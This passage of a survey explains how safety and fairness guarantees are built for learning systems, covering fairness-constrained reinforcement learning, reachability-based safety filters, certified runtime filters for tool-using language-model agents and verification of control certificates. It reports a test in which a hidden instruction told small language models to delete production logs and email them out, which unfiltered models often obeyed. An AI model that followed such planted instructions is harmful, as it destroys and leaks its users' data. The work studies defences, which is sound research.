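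Yin and colleagues treat the problem as constrained reinforcement learning. The state is the distribution of scores, qualifications and groups in the population, and the action is a set of thresholds. Each step has a loss and a disparity, both between 0 and 1. The learner minimises its total loss over H steps while keeping the total disparity below a limit.

Because the limit applies to the total, the learner can accept more disparity now in return for less later. With a limit of 5 over 100 steps, for example, a lender could have a disparity of 0.2 in each of the first 20 steps if it kept the average over the other 80 at 0.0125 or less. A rule that capped every step at 0.05 would forbid this, even if it were the only way to reach a state where the groups are equal.

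Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, works in episodes of H steps:

1. From all the data so far, it estimates two Q-values for each action, one for future reward (the opposite of loss) and one for future fairness (the opposite of disparity).
2. It adds a bonus to both estimates for actions it knows little about, so that it tries them. This is the "upper confidence bound", or UCB, in the name.
3. It combines the two estimates into one score, reward + ν × fairness, and tends to choose actions with high scores. Thresholds can take any value, so it divides the possible thresholds into regions, picks a region and then chooses at random within it.
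4. After each episode, it raises ν if its estimate of total fairness is below the required level and lowers it otherwise. ν therefore acts as a price on unfairness.

Yin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret over K episodes of H steps grows no faster than H²√(d³K), apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features the learner uses to describe a state and an action. The same bound holds for the "distortion", the amount by which total disparity exceeds its limit. Averaged per step, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

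The bound is far too loose to reassure a bank. With H = 100 and d = 10, the average regret per step over K episodes is at most about 3,200/√K, ignoring constants. Regret per step can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 10 million.

It also rests on several assumptions:

- Some policy meets the fairness requirement with room to spare.
- The learner sees the whole state, and the rule by which people respond does not change over time.
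- Rewards, disparities and transition probabilities are all linear functions of the d features.
- Similar thresholds have similar features.

The linearity assumption is the hardest to meet, because the state is an entire population. Yin and colleagues used a pretrained neural network to find features that roughly satisfied it. Regret is also an incomplete measure, because it compares the learner with the best policy from the state in which each episode starts. If one episode starts where the last one ended, regret does not penalize the learner for having left the population in a bad state.

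In simulations, L-UCBFair did better than the bound suggests. Yin and colleagues tested it on populations that followed replicator dynamics, some with invented scores and others with scores fitted to census data. Higher acceptance rates lowered qualification in the tests with invented scores, as in the lending example. Policies that optimised each step, with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, widened the gap between the groups' qualification rates. On the census-based population, one of them also increasingly violated demographic parity. L-UCBFair gave up some immediate reward, but it raised qualification in both groups and had a lower average loss. In one test, both loss and disparity fell over 2,000 rounds of training.

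The learner could also aim directly for equal qualification rates. A lender that optimises one step at a time cannot do this, because its decisions affect who gets a loan today but not who is already qualified. In that test, a standard deep learning method without any guarantee reached a similar state to L-UCBFair, with a lower loss.

*Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) reports a similar result. With known dynamics, fairness reduced utility over a short horizon, but the two were aligned over a long one. Both papers rely on models of how people respond, so they show that accepting a short-term loss can be worthwhile, but not that it would be for a real population.

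### Changing the payoffs

A planner can also steer learners by paying them. In the coordination game with habits *a* and *b*, people drift towards the worse habit, *b*, if fewer than a third follow *a*. Suppose 20% do. Following *a* then earns 0.4 on average and following *b* earns 0.8, so a bonus of just over 0.4 for following *a* makes it the better choice. The necessary bonus shrinks as more people follow *a*. Once their share passes one third, the planner can stop paying and the population will still move to the better equilibrium.

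This calculation requires the planner to know how the players learn. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the planner doesn't know this. The planner makes small random changes to the payoffs and records, typically at only five moments, how the players' strategies move. It then fits a polynomial to these movements. Many polynomials would fit so few points, so the method considers only those in which probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and players move towards strategies that currently give them higher payoffs.

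The planner then uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method. It calculates a series of payments that the fitted model predicts will bring play close to the target, while trying to keep the payments small and avoid abrupt changes in them. It makes only the first payment, observes what the players do and recalculates.

In simulations, this method steered play to the better equilibrium in a coordination game and stabilized play in games where learners would otherwise cycle or behave chaotically. With so little data, it worked better than two established ways of fitting a model.

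Canyakmaz and colleagues' method needs far less data than L-UCBFair because they assume that the planner knows the original payoffs and sees everyone's strategies, and that the players follow a fixed, smooth rule. They contrast their method with two others from 2024. Zhang and colleagues steer learners who are known only to have low regret and may otherwise behave adversarially. Huang and colleagues handle games with many states, but assume that the learning rule belongs to a known, finite list.

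The condition that players move towards whatever currently has the higher payoff also excludes people who look ahead. In the coordination game, someone who expected the planner to raise the bonus might keep habit *b* until it did. The planner would then face an opponent who was trying to shape its behaviour in turn.

### Who sets the target?

Someone has to choose a target for each of these methods, since the mathematics does not determine it. In the main lending example, unconstrained lending and the feedback law both end with 43% of each group qualified. This closes the gap, but the first group falls 17 points while the second rises 23, so the overall share rises only from 40% to 43%. Demographic parity ends with 44% qualified overall, nearly all of them in one group.

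A regulator who cared only about the number of qualified people would instead have the bank permanently keep its threshold at 0.5 for both groups, because nearly everyone would eventually become qualified. But the bank would still reject 31% of qualified applicants, and it would have to forgo the extra profit it could make by lowering the threshold. The improvement would also depend on denying loans to some applicants in the early rounds, while mostly benefiting later ones.

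The bank, the regulator and the applicants may rank these outcomes differently. The applicants have to change their behaviour, but they have no say in the target in any of the models.

A further problem is that learning the response means experimenting on real people. L-UCBFair's bonus leads it to try thresholds whose effects are uncertain. Its guarantee limits the total disparity, not the harm to any one applicant, and allows violations while the algorithm learns. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on actual populations, which may be "practically and ethically fraught". They add that violations may be hard to justify to the people affected when the guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold.

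Raab accepts that online learning is to some degree live experimentation, but prefers to see it as learning from past mistakes, since the alternative is not to learn from one's actions at all. This is a good argument for studying the effects of policies that a bank would have used anyway, but a weaker defence of trying a policy just to see what happens, because some effects outlast the experiment. Under the alternative payoffs, the qualified share of a group would normally rise from 35% towards 100%. If the bank tested a threshold of 1 for one round, the share would drop to 29%, below the tipping point of 31%, and would keep falling even after the bank went back to its usual policy.

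## Can safety be guaranteed when the response is unknown or hostile?

A planner that does not know how people will respond can experiment on them to find out, but this puts them at some risk. Alternatively, it can assume a limit on how far they could respond and look for a guarantee that holds for every response within that limit, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

### How far a fairness rule can slip

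*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to a model that met a fairness rule on its training data. The paper assumes that each group's data can then shift by at most an amount B, and calculates the worst violation that could result.

Take a bank that must meet demographic parity (equal acceptance rates). Suppose the share of qualified people in a group can change, but qualified people's scores stay as they were, and so do unqualified people's. For two groups, Chen and colleagues proved that

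new gap in acceptance rates ≤ old gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where TPR is the share of a group's qualified applicants that the bank accepts, and FPR is the share of its unqualified applicants that the bank accepts. If these are 70% and 20% in both groups, and ten more people in every hundred become qualified, the acceptance rate rises by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. At worst, one group's rate rises by 5 points while the other's falls by 5. A bank that starts with no gap can therefore end up with one of at most 0.1.

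The bound is exact when the groups move in opposite directions. In the main lending example, a bank under demographic parity accepted 44% of each group. The qualified share then rose from 60% to 74% in one group and fell from 20% to 12% in the other. If the bank had kept its thresholds, it would next have accepted about 52% of the first group and 39% of the second, and the formula gives the same gap of about 13 percentage points. When both groups move in the same direction, the bound is larger than the actual gap.

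The formula also shows that accuracy has a drawback. The better a model separates qualified from unqualified applicants, the more its acceptance rates can change when qualification changes. A model that accepts people at random has equal TPR and FPR, so changes in qualification cannot create a gap.

To test the bound, Chen and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from 2014 and applied them to the same states in 2018. The bound exceeded the actual change in the gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Moving classifiers from one state to another called for a different bound, which was useful only for some thresholds. Nobody had deployed these classifiers, so the shifts were not responses to them.

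Someone still has to supply B, and the formula covers only one shift. If the qualified shares can move by 10 points every round and the bank never changes its policy, the bound grows from 0.1 after one round to 0.5 after five. A policy that adjusts between rounds may do better, but calculating how much better requires a multi-step model.

### A game against the environment

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a car travelling fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but it could make one impossible to prevent by braking. Control engineers therefore look for the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Reachability analysis finds this set by treating the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary who controls everything the system does not. Bajcsy and Fisac extend the game to people by letting the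 adversary choose any human behaviour that the designer considers possible.

Suppose a false rumour is spreading on a social media platform. Each day the number of accounts sharing it doubles. The platform can then correct up to 3,000 of them, after which a hostile group can add up to 1,000. The platform has failed if the number ever exceeds 5,000. In thousands, if x accounts share the rumour today, the platform corrects a and the group adds h, tomorrow's number is

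x′ = max(2x − a, 0) + h

The margin ℓ(x) = 5 − x measures how far the platform is from failure. Let V(x) be the smallest margin it will ever have, if it plays as well as possible and the group does its worst. Then

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over a of min over h of V(x′)}

The margin must be adequate today, and the platform must have a move that keeps it adequate whatever the group does. We solve the equation by starting with V = ℓ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application accounts for one more day into the future.

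| Sharers today (thousands) | Worst case tomorrow | Margin today | Worst margin within 1 day | Worst margin within 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | −3 | −9 |

The first three rows never change again, so the safe set is everything up to 2,000 sharers. With 3,000, the platform is well below the limit but can no longer guarantee staying there. Even 2,100 is too many, because the number can grow to 2,200, 2,400, 2,800, 3,600 and then 5,200.

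This guarantee holds whatever the group's motives or knowledge, as long as it never adds more than 1,000 accounts a day. The group may have read the platform's code or spent months adapting to its policy. This is the main advantage of worst-case reasoning in a responsive environment. But if the group can add 2,000 accounts a day, the platform has no safe state. Even from zero, the number can grow to 2,000, then 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000.

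### Barrier functions and safety filters

Calculating V for every state becomes impractical when the state has many variables. A barrier function is a certificate that avoids this calculation. It is a function b that is at least zero on a proposed safe set and negative outside it, and from every state in the set some action must keep b from falling too fast. In discrete time, the condition is

b(x′) ≥ βb(x), for a fixed β of at least 0 and below 1

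With β = 0.5, b can lose at most half its value in a step, so it never becomes negative. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) gives the continuous version, in which the rate at which b may fall shrinks to zero as b does.

In the rumour example, b(x) = 2 − x works. If 1,000 accounts share the rumour today, b is 1 and must be at least 0.5 tomorrow, so at most 1,500 accounts can share it then. The platform must therefore make at least 1,500 corrections.

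A safety filter uses such a calculation to supervise a policy designed for another purpose. Bajcsy and Fisac divide it into a fallback policy that only tries to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for intervening. Suppose the platform's recommender is trained for engagement and makes as few corrections as it can. With 1,000 sharers, it proposes 1,000 corrections. The worst case tomorrow is 2,000 sharers, which is still safe, so the filter allows the action. If the recommender proposes only 500 corrections, the worst case is 2,500 sharers, which is unsafe, so the filter substitutes the full 3,000 corrections.

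This filter is the least restrictive one possible, but it intervenes abruptly. The barrier condition would have required 1,500 corrections in the same state, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) compares the two approaches for a robot hand. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), barrier functions can be short-sighted, whereas reachability looks ahead by design.

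Bajcsy and Fisac state as a theorem that if the monitor is accurate and classifies the starting state as safe, the filtered system never fails, whatever policy it runs and however people behave within the assumed bounds. This is because the filter permits only actions after which the fallback still works. A weak fallback gives the same guarantee for a smaller set of states. For example, if the platform's fallback makes only 2,000 corrections a day, the guarantee holds only up to 1,000 sharers.

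### Learned filters for language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac would like to use such filters in conversation. A chatbot that tells a child to put popcorn in a bowl may cause harm later, if the child microwaves a metal bowl. A filter could change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. No equation describes what a child will do next, so the filter has to learn from examples or simulations.

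In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter of this kind, ReGuard, from a language model with about a billion parameters. ReGuard takes a text description of the situation as input, but its training score depends on outcomes in a simulator, such as collisions. In one task, a language model steers a car past obstacles by choosing from a short list of moves. The table shows how often each system reached the goal when it chose every action itself.

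| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart's total below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five, but eight carts are too few to show that any of these systems is better than another.

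Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other driving models, and compared it with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a failure. That monitor barely raised the success rate, even when paired with a skilled recovery policy, because it raised the alarm too late. In the rumour example, a monitor that checks only one day ahead would not raise the alarm until more than 3,500 accounts were sharing the rumour, although the platform can no longer prevent failure once more than 2,000 are.

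In a third task, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver, played by another language model. Its interventions raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals. The researchers had supplied the correct action, so ReGuard only needed to find persuasive words. The simulated driver also never changed, whereas a real driver who received urgent warnings at 72% of steps, as this one did, might learn to ignore them.

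### Why a learned value function loses the guarantee

The theorem requires an accurate monitor, but ReGuard's monitor misses many unsafe actions. Of the actions after which ReGuard's fallback policy failed, the monitor classified only 56% as unsafe.

Part of the problem lies in the training method. The recursion for V is not a contraction, so standard reinforcement learning may not converge on it. Researchers therefore use a discounted version:

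V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

where x′ is the next state under the best action and the worst response. This gives some credit for today's margin even if disaster is certain later. Let γ = 0.9 in the rumour example, and count the margin as −1 once the platform has failed. The values at 3,600, 2,800 and 2,400 sharers are −0.76, −0.46 and −0.16, which correctly mark these states as unsafe. But at 2,200 and 2,100 the values are 0.14 and 0.41, so a filter that trusted them would treat two doomed states as safe. Raising γ shrinks this error without removing it.

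Neural networks add further errors. Pandya and colleagues' recursion also averages over what the agent might observe next, so a 99% chance of a value of 1 and a 1% chance of −1 yield a value of 0.98, which looks safe.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that restore the guarantee. Every state and action that the network rates as safe must satisfy the constraint now, and must lead to a state where the network rates some action as safe. A computer can check both conditions if the network is small and the dynamics are known. On four simple control problems, ordinary networks had no certified safe states, whereas the paper's network design kept a substantial safe set.

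Another precaution is to keep the system away from the safety boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that existing barrier filters can let a language model's text come arbitrarily close to a toxicity threshold, where a small modelling error could push it over. Their filter enforces a minimum distance, but they have tested it only in simulations with a small language model.

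### One certificate for every agent

The owner of a language-model agent that can delete files or send payments may replace the model every few months, and a guarantee about one model may not hold for the next. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this problem by certifying the filter instead of the agent.

An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether a person has confirmed the change. The answers together form the state s, which replaces the agent's full transcript and makes the number of states finite. The filter lists the actions permitted in each state, which always include stopping and handing over to a person.

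The next step is to estimate from logs how likely each action is to lead to each state. Baheri and Wei surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains every probability distribution within a distance r of it:

r = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

Here n is the number of records used, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the chance that at least one of the sets misses the truth. With n = 1,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.13. This distance counts shifted probability twice, once for the outcome that loses it and once for the outcome that gains it, so up to 6.4% of the probability could belong to an outcome that never appeared in the logs. If that outcome is harmful and the agent can repeat the action 20 times, the bound on the risk is 1 − 0.936²⁰, or 73%. The filter would have to forbid the action or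 use more data.

The number of records n must be fixed in advance because the logs come from an agent that reacts to what it sees, so how often it tried an action may depend on how earlier attempts turned out. Using exactly the first n records avoids this bias. If there are fewer than n records, the method rules out no possible outcome, including the worst.

The bound on harm within k steps then follows from another recursion:

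V̄_k(s) = the highest average of V̄_{k−1}(s′), over every permitted action and every distribution in its confidence set

Harmful states have a value of 1 and a safe stop has a value of 0. The calculation assumes a hostile agent and the worst environment consistent with the logs, whereas in the rumour game the system defended itself against a hostile environment. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent behind the filter has a probability of at most V̄_T of causing harm within T steps.

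Baheri and Wei first tested this on a grid where they knew the true probabilities. The filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Across 200 sets of simulated logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. However, the filter forbade about half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every record.

In a simulated file system, none of the logs contained a harmful sequence. A simpler method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, yet a hostile agent caused harm in every trial. The robust filter prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

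The researchers then put seven controllers behind one filter built from a scripted agent's logs. The controllers were the scripted agent itself and three small Qwen2.5 language models, with each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a hidden instruction told it to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows four of the seven controllers.

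| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The filter also helped the 3-billion-parameter model succeed, because when the filter blocked a premature change of permissions, the model went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped.

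### When history matters

The certificate assumes that the chosen facts and the action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei also prove a version for when this is only approximately true. Let η be the largest difference that the rest of the history can make to the probabilities of the next state, measured in the same way as r. Over T steps, the bound on the risk rises by at most Tη/2. With η = 0.01, at most half a percentage point of probability can move to a worse outcome at each step. Over 20 steps this adds 20 × 0.01/2 = 0.1, which raises a certified bound of 5% to 15%.

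Engineers would find it hard to show that η is so small. In the file system, the largest difference between histories was 0.08, which would add 0.4 over ten steps. Chance alone could have produced a difference of up to 0.20, so the logs could not show whether there was a problem. The test can still detect serious mistakes. When the researchers deleted the fact that records confirmation, it flagged four of the seven pairs with enough data.

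### When the environment recognises the agent

The certificate can cover every agent only because Baheri and Wei assume that the transition probabilities depend on the state and action but not on which agent chose the action. They state that this excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity. A file system meets the assumption because it carries out a delete command the same way whoever sends it, but people and other learning programs often respond to the same action differently depending on who takes it.

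Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent checks a random half of them with the supplier first. Fraudsters know this and mostly stay away, so only 1% of the invoices it pays unchecked are fraudulent. The company uses a large set of logs to certify that the risk of at least one fraud in ten unchecked payments is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%. It then replaces the agent with one that never checks. Fraudsters notice the change, and soon 20% of invoices are fraudulent. The risk over ten payments is now 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, but the certificate still appears to cover the new agent because the filter permits unchecked payments.

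The trial of careful and aggressive driving styles failed for the same reason. The logs come from the old policy's P_π, but the new policy produces a different P_π, which may lie outside every confidence set. More logs from the old agent would make this worse by shrinking the sets around the wrong probabilities.

The company could collect new logs after each change of agent and certify again once the fraudsters' behavior had stabilized, but it would lose the main advantage of the method and have no protection in the meantime. It could also widen the confidence sets. If changing the agent can move the transition probabilities by at most ε, measured in the same way as η, the argument for history applies again and the bound rises by at most Tε/2. Like the error floor for agents that act over many steps, this term does not shrink with more data. In the invoice example, ε is 0.38, so ten steps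 add 1.9 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The game against the environment doesn't have this problem, because its adversary can already respond to the policy in any way within the limit. But if the company assumed that any unchecked invoice might be fraudulent, the filter would forbid all unchecked payments.

### Does alignment need control theory?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Much of this research tests particular models, and the results may not generalise to other models or situations. Control theory offers explicit models of a system, its disturbances and the conditions under which a guarantee holds. Perrier also wants researchers to specify where each safeguard acts, from hardware to regulation, so that they can study how safeguards at different levels interact.

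Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, show what such a model could look like. They define an agent's level of agency by how much of its own control system it may change while running, from its parameters to its choice of tools and finally its goals. Each kind of change can be harmless alone, but all of them, along with delays, reduce the same stability margin. An agent that learns faster must therefore switch between strategies less often. This is a good reason not to approve each kind of change separately. However, Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify for language models. Stability also means only that the system returns to its target, which may be a bad one.

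Critics reply that large AI systems are too complex for such models. Perrier answers that control theory has methods for uncertain and partly observed systems, and that even a rough model can yield useful bounds. The results on file systems support this answer, since a few yes-or-no facts were enough to control models that nobody could analyse directly.

The case is weaker when the system to be modelled includes people. Bajcsy and Fisac, who favour the approach, say that engineers still lack models of human behaviour that work across contexts. They hope that generative AI can supply such models by simulating people. A guarantee would then depend on how well the simulation matched real people, including their responses to systems that do not exist yet. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such methods to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, which does not rule out rare disasters.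 *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter that assists racing drivers without explicitly modelling their intentions, but the danger there is physical and easy to define.

Many other failures are hard to define. A car can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that it has humiliated someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish all true failures from those the AI can recognise, and their theorem covers only the failures it can recognise. Perrier suggests that robust methods can allow for attempts to exploit a badly specified goal. This works if the designer has described the possible errors, but it cannot protect against a harm that nobody listed. A designer could protect Bob by classing his conversion to conspiracy theories as a failure, but would still have to decide whether Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise was also one.

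Covering what the designer does not know makes the agent over-cautious. In Baheri and Wei's framework, a filter that always stops the agent meets any limit on risk, but it is useless. In a moving car, stopping the agent may not be safe either. The designer has to decide which human behaviour is too unlikely to cover, and that choice can determine whether any guarantee exists. In the rumour example, the platform can guarantee safety against a group that adds up to 1,500 accounts a day, but not against one that can add slightly more.

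## How are these guarantees checked?

A guarantee about a learning system can fail in three ways. The theorem's conclusion may not follow from its assumptions. The trained system may lack a property that the theorem requires. Or people may respond to the system in a way that the assumptions exclude. The company that replaced its invoice-checking agent had this last problem, because the fraudsters changed their behaviour.

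### Is the theorem right?

Other researchers check most theorems in this field by reading the written proofs. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof mechanically. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used Lean to check that Q-learning and a simpler method, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, converge with probability 1. These results assume a fixed MDP, so they don't cover environments that respond to the policy, though the theory of those environments builds on them. In control theory, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, proved in Lean that if a function meets the standard conditions for a certificate, the system is stable or safe.

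A proof assistant such as Lean checks the theorem but not what people later write about it. For example, Lean could confirm Mandal's higher error floor without supporting the general conclusion the paper draws from it.

### A Lyapunov function by hand

To apply a theorem to a particular system, someone has to show that the system meets the theorem's conditions. For stability, the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of distance from the target state. V must be zero at the target, and at every other state in some region containing the target, it must be positive and decrease with each step. If the system also cannot leave the region, every path that starts there leads to the target.

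Take the room whose temperature error x grows by 10% a minute without control. A controller tries to subtract 0.6x each minute, but the equipment can change the temperature by at most 1 degree a minute. The next error is then

x′ = 0.5x, if x is between 0 and 1.67

x′ = 1.1x − 1, if x is above 1.67

and the same with the signs reversed if the room is too cold. Let V = x². In the lower range the error halves, so V falls to a quarter of its value. In the upper range V falls as long as 1.1x − 1 is less than x, which means as long as x is below 10. The room therefore returns to its target from any error of less than 10 degrees. From an error of 12 degrees it goes to 12.2 and keeps getting worse.

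This short calculation covers infinitely many starting temperatures and the whole future of each, without simulating any of them.

### Checking a neural certificate

A drone controlled by a neural network is too complicated for this, so engineers often train a second neural network to serve as V. Training can make V fall at millions of sampled states, but V may still fail to fall at some state between them.

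A constraint solver can check the whole region by searching for a state where V does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain V and check again.

Some solvers can also return a less definite answer, "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the claim has a solution, so the certificate may or may not be valid. This is a particular problem near the target, where V and its rate of fall both approach zero, and many tools leave out a small ball around the target. Cao and colleagues rechecked certificates that earlier tools had found for 19 systems and could confirm only 11 under the exact conditions. Four of the other eight ended in δ-sat, so they may still be valid.

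In Cao and colleagues' method, a language model proposes a certificate, solvers check the conditions they can handle, and the model tries to write Lean proofs of the rest. The method verified 81 of 105 test systems. Used alone, the solvers verified 59 of those 81 certificates and Lean proofs verified 64. The solvers were much faster, but Lean could settle many cases the solvers could not, involving functions such as cosines.

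The other main approach is branch-and-bound. The program calculates a value at the middle of a region and uses a limit on the slope to bound the value everywhere else in it. If the bound is not good enough, the program splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

In the room example, V falls when x − x′ = 1 − 0.1x is positive. Suppose a program has to check that this holds for every error x from 2 to 9 degrees, given only that the slope is no steeper than 0.2. At the midpoint, 5.5, the value is 0.45. The ends are 3.5 degrees away, so the value there could be as low as 0.45 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.25, and the program has to split the range. The half from 2 to 5.5 passes because its lowest possible value is 0.275. The program has to split the upper half once more, and both pieces then pass.

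The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each side of a region into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables and 100 million for eight. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of pieces by also bounding how fast the slope can change. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing neural network verifier to the problem. The table gives the time each method took to check that V falls.

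| System | State variables | *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 13 seconds | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | 8 minutes | 58 hours, for a weaker property |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | not tested |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | not tested | not verified |

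The two columns are not directly comparable because the networks, regions and computers differed. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues could prove only that it never leaves a certain region. For the twelve-variable drone, they simulated more than a million paths, and all of them reached the target, but longer searches often found states that violated the conditions.

Running time depends on more than the number of variables. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses networks made of flat pieces, so the slope of V is constant within each piece. Its program lists all the pieces and checks each one. It trained and verified a certificate for an epidemic model with ten variables in 77 seconds, but needed 53 minutes for a robot arm with four. Two leading general-purpose verifiers could not check either certificate within an hour. The paper also proves that the verification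 problem is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast for every network.

Other certificates establish different properties. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) certifies that an eight-variable drone has at least a 97.8% chance of reaching its goal and avoiding danger. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) verifies a region in which a controller makes a ten-variable drone's paths converge. In simulation, some paths left that region and the controller brought them back, but the certificate did not guarantee that it would.

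All these methods need equations for the system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* states that its method cannot certify an unknown system. The method can allow for a limited error in the equations, but the guarantee then holds only if the real error stays within that limit. If the room's temperature error grows by 20% a minute instead of 10%, the controller can recover only from errors below 5 degrees. A room that starts 7 degrees too warm will get steadily warmer, even though the original calculation contains no mistake. When the system includes people, the equations must also include how they respond.

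### Model checking of games

A Lyapunov function usually describes a system whose controller is fixed. Model checking can handle several parties that choose their own strategies if the game is finite.

Suppose a car is trying to merge into another lane. At each attempt, the driver beside it can make room, which gives the car an 80% chance of success, or close the gap, which gives it a 50% chance. A model checker can calculate how many attempts the car needs for at least a 90% chance of merging, whatever the driver does. Working backwards from the last attempt, it finds that the worst-case chance of success is 50% with one attempt, 75% with two, 87.5% with three and 93.75% with four, so the car needs four attempts.

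PRISM-games is a widely applicable tool for checking these guarantees. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that the user describes each player with variables that have finitely many values and rules for how those variables change, possibly at random. The program then builds the entire game, checks it against a logical specification and produces strategies that meet the specification.

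Model checking builds the entire game, which limits how large the game can be. Suppose five learning agents each have a policy that is a single probability, rounded to one of 100 levels. Their policies can combine in 10 billion ways, before the model includes anything about the world they act in. If each agent has three possible actions, each of those states has 243 combinations of moves. Model checking therefore suits small games, or simplified versions of larger ones, and someone has to justify the simplification. The result also covers only the moves in the model. If the driver could brake suddenly in front of the car, the 93.75% figure would no longer hold.

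### Estimating how strongly people respond

The assumptions may still not hold for the people involved. In many of this field's results, the crucial one is that sensitivity is limited, so a developer would like to measure it.

The most direct check is a randomised deployment. Suppose the bank that forecasts defaults uses a forecast of 1 for ten randomly chosen towns and a forecast of 2 for ten others. If defaults average 1.5 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, raising the forecast by one unit raised defaults by about 0.5. With only 20 towns, this estimate is rough. If town averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

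If the bank wants every town to get the new forecast eventually, it can switch the towns at different times, in random order. Suppose defaults rise from 1.5 to 2.4 in the towns that have switched, and from 1.5 to 1.9 in those still waiting. The rise in the waiting towns shows that 0.4 of the increase would have happened anyway, perhaps because of the economy, so the response is the other 0.5. The towns that switched first also show how the response builds up over time, which a short trial would miss.

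Both designs require that people respond only to the policy in their own town. If borrowers hear from relatives about the bank's rules in other towns, the estimate may be too low.

Even a perfect experiment gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. The theorems require an upper bound that holds for every pair of policies, and the bank has compared only one pair. It has also compared only averages, and the spread of the data may have changed too. An estimate of 0.5 therefore rules out a sensitivity of 0.3 but doesn't establish that the sensitivity is below 1.

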